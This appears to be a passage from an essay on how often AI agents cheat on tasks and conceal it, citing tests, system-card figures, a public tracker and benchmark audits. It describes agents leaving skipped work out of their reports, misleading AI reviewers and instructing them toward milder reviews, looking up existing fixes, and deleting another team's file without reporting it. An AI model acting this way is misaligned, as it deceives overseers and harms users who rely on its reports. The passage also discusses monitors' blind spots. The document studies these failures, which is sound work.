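Dai also objects that training an AI to get good ratings from people rewards whatever influences those people, who can react badly to many kinds of input. Dai worries that Shulman's methods would mostly replace obvious disasters, such as a takeover, with less obvious ones, such as people gradually adopting mistaken values. The arithmetic of repeated checks depends on a constant catch rate, but training against a model of human judgement can lower that rate, as it did in the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

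Shulman replied that trustworthy AI could greatly strengthen the processes that make science self-correcting, with easy cross-examination, test sets and forecasts on every sort of question, including philosophical ones. Dai doubts that these methods would work as well for philosophy as for science, since people understand much less about how philosophy makes progress. Shulman's reply also depends on already having trustworthy AI, so it is less useful to a company that is still trying to build it.

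### How well current systems hide their cheating

Current AI systems are far from the standard of 1 in 19,500. They cheat often enough for testers to catch them regularly, and they sometimes admit it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, had worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He had not seen these models tell a clearly intentional, direct lie. When he asked one whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. But in its reports, it had often not mentioned the missing work, or had mentioned it in a limitations section without making clear that it had skipped part of the task.

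Other AI systems were easier to mislead than Greenblatt was. AI reviewers sometimes accepted write-ups that described work the agent had not done, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. In some runs, the agent cheated and achieved less but received better reviews. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

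Greenblatt suspects the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training rather than a coherent plan to deceive. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

In tests reported in July 2026, models were less forthcoming. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model may be more willing to admit that it left something undone than that it broke a rule.

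#### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks like those mentioned earlier, and published the results in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that card, compares it with Opus 4.6:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6, without → with a warning | Claude Mythos Preview, without → with a warning |
|---|---|---|
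| Coding | 45.0% → 37.5% | 37.5% → 20.0% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% → 31.6% | 13.3% → 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case, but it still cheated in a fifth of its attempts at the impossible coding tasks after an explicit warning. Models have improved more at reporting honestly on finished work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

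#### Gray Swan's tracker

For an outside comparison, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

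Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA give these results for the share of runs with cheating:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even at 0.8%, a tester who watched 100 typical runs would have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one cheat. The test counts only the cheats it detects, so the best models could be either more honest than the others or better at hiding their cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results more trustworthy. But the scenarios are ordinary tasks with recognisable forms of cheating, so a low score does not show that a model would report uncertain research accurately.

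### Why catches cannot reveal what people miss

All these figures count only what testers found. If a company's judge catches 80% of false outputs, 40 catches in a month mean there were 50 and ten got through. If the judge catches 4%, the same 40 catches mean there were 1,000 and 960 got through. If catches fall to ten the next month, the system may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection.

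Lists of known incidents have the same limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their authority and used some form of deception. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users. These lists show that misbehaviour occurs and what forms it takes, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed or how many incidents users failed to notice.

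Closer inspection often finds much more cheating. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of attempts at Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis's own audit found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when the models had not been warned against it. On average, models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The audits covered different models and attempts, so better detection may explain only part of the difference.

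Audits of coding tests have also found many false successes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to examine Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts to fix real software bugs. In 63% of them, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply when Jain and colleagues restricted its internet access and blocked the history of past changes. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

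Two independent judges can estimate how many false papers they both missed by comparing the ones they found. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second judge found half of the first judge's 40, so probably found about half of all the false papers, which would make the total about 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 would remain undetected.

The estimate includes only errors that at least one of the judges could have noticed. If another 300 papers contained errors in a blind spot that both judges share, the judges' lists would be the same, and they would still estimate that 30 false papers had got through when the true number was 330. Planted tests can reveal such a blind spot, but only if whoever plants the errors knows to include that kind.
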